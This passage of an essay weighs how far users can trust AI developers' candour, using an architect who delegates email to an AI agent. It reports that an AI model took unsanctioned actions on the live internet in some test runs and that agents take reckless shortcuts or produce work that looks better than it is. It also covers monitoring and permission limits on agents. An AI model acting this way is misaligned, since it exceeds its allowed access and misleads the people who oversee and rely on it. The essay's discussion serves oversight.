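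Amodei replied that some of these matters, including the letter, could have been handled better, but he defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos, applying strict filters against biological weapons and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of these decisions.

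Costly decisions are better evidence of caution than statements, because a company that cared only about sales would be less likely to make such decisions. The policy change still matters to anyone who trusts the company because of its commitments. The company avoids breaking a promise by openly withdrawing it, but people then have less to hold the company to. The architect should therefore check which promises are still in force.

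### Ignorance the developer does not know it has

However honest developers are, they can disclose only the gaps in their knowledge that they have noticed. If they have missed one, they may give assurances that are confident, sincere and wrong, like a guide whose map predates a landslide that removed the path.

Anthropic has found several such gaps. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month lapse in the classifiers it uses against chemical and biological weapons, then revised its past assessment of that risk for the worse. The people who wrote the earlier assessment had believed it, and anyone who relied on it had trusted them.

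The search for the 2026 break-ins went wrong in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. It had overlooked other transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across these transcripts and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

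The July announcement was sincere but incomplete, and the company discovered the gap partly because an outsider had asked to see its records. Outside review makes it harder to hide a known problem, and it can lead staff to look in places they had forgotten. But reviewers who see only what the company has thought to collect may miss the same problems it does.

### Published failures as evidence of candour

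Defenders of proxy trust can reply that we know about these faults mostly because the companies published them. Mowshowitz makes this case in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August report. Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it did not have to, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. He counts this in its favour, provided that it has not silently left out the worst. OpenAI's account of its goblins was a much less serious example of the same openness.

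A published failure is better evidence of candour when the company could have kept it quiet. Anthropic could probably have said nothing about its failed audit, so that disclosure is good evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in nine of 43 runs. The UK institute had already made the incident public in August, so Anthropic deserves credit for investigating it further but not for revealing it.

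Published failures also cannot show how many remain unpublished. Suppose one company has ten serious failures and publishes all ten, while another has forty and publishes ten. Customers of both companies see ten failures. To tell the two apart, somebody has to compare what each company publishes with what it knows, as METR did when it read the internal version of Anthropic's report. California's suit alleges a gap between what OpenAI knew and what it published.

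The reply therefore partly succeeds. Anthropic's disclosures are a good reason to think it more candid than a company that publishes only successes, and to take its warnings seriously, but a much weaker reason to treat its silence as a sign of safety. The architect should believe the company if it warns that an agent takes reckless shortcuts. But if it reports no problem with attachments, she learns only that it found none or chose not to mention those it found.

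### What such trust permits a user to do

Someone can trust a company's candour and still check its product. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust and think people could not sensibly believe one another without it. Nguyen's kind of trust, in which a person stops asking whether something will do its job, is therefore wrong for an agent whose makers are still asking that question. Benjamin Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" to mean a justified wariness towards uses of AI that may conflict with a person's interests. The architect has some reason for it, since the company that makes her software gains when she hands over more of her work.

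Vigilance would not insult a candid company, just as the guide without a map would hardly be offended if his client watched her footing. It mostly means giving the agent less of the discretion that Baier thought came with trust:

- The agent can read the architect's inbox and draft replies, but a separate part of the program, which the model cannot override, stops it from sending attachments or accepting quotations.
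- It can move appointments and file messages, because she can reverse both.
- It cannot delete anything permanently, and it cannot open the folders of clients whose work is confidential unless she grants access for a particular task.
- She widens these permissions one at a time, and narrows them again when she learns that the model has changed.

She also has to decide what to check. Suppose the agent sends 400 messages a month without attachments and mishandles 2 per cent of them at random. If she reads 40 chosen at random, she has about a 55 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often the agent goes wrong, but a poor way to stop any particular mistake. If another 30 messages a month have drawings attached, she can check all of those before they go out, which takes less effort than the random sample and guards against the mistake she fears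 most.

Checking works less well when mistakes are hard to see. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a "slippery" quality in work with current systems, where the apparent quality of their output improves faster than its actual quality, especially on tasks that are hard to check. Having a second copy of the AI review the work helps but has limitations. The architect should therefore check against something the agent did not write. She can compare the address on an email with her own client list, and look in the sent folder instead of reading the agent's summary of what it sent.

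She can do this for addresses and dates. Judging whether the agent had summarised a planning dispute fairly would be much harder, because she would have to read the whole correspondence herself. Checking such work may take as long as doing it, and the company's candour gives her no good reason to skip the check. She could give the agent a smaller part of the task, such as finding the relevant letters and putting them in order, and then read them herself.

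Warnings also have to reach the people who need them. Hardly any architect will read a 186-page risk report, and one who does will find little in it about email. The deployer of her email agent is better placed to read the report, see that a tendency to take reckless shortcuts matters for an agent with access to calendars, and either restrict the agent or tell customers about the risk. If the deployer instead advertised an inbox that nobody needed to watch, the developer's warning would not have reached her.
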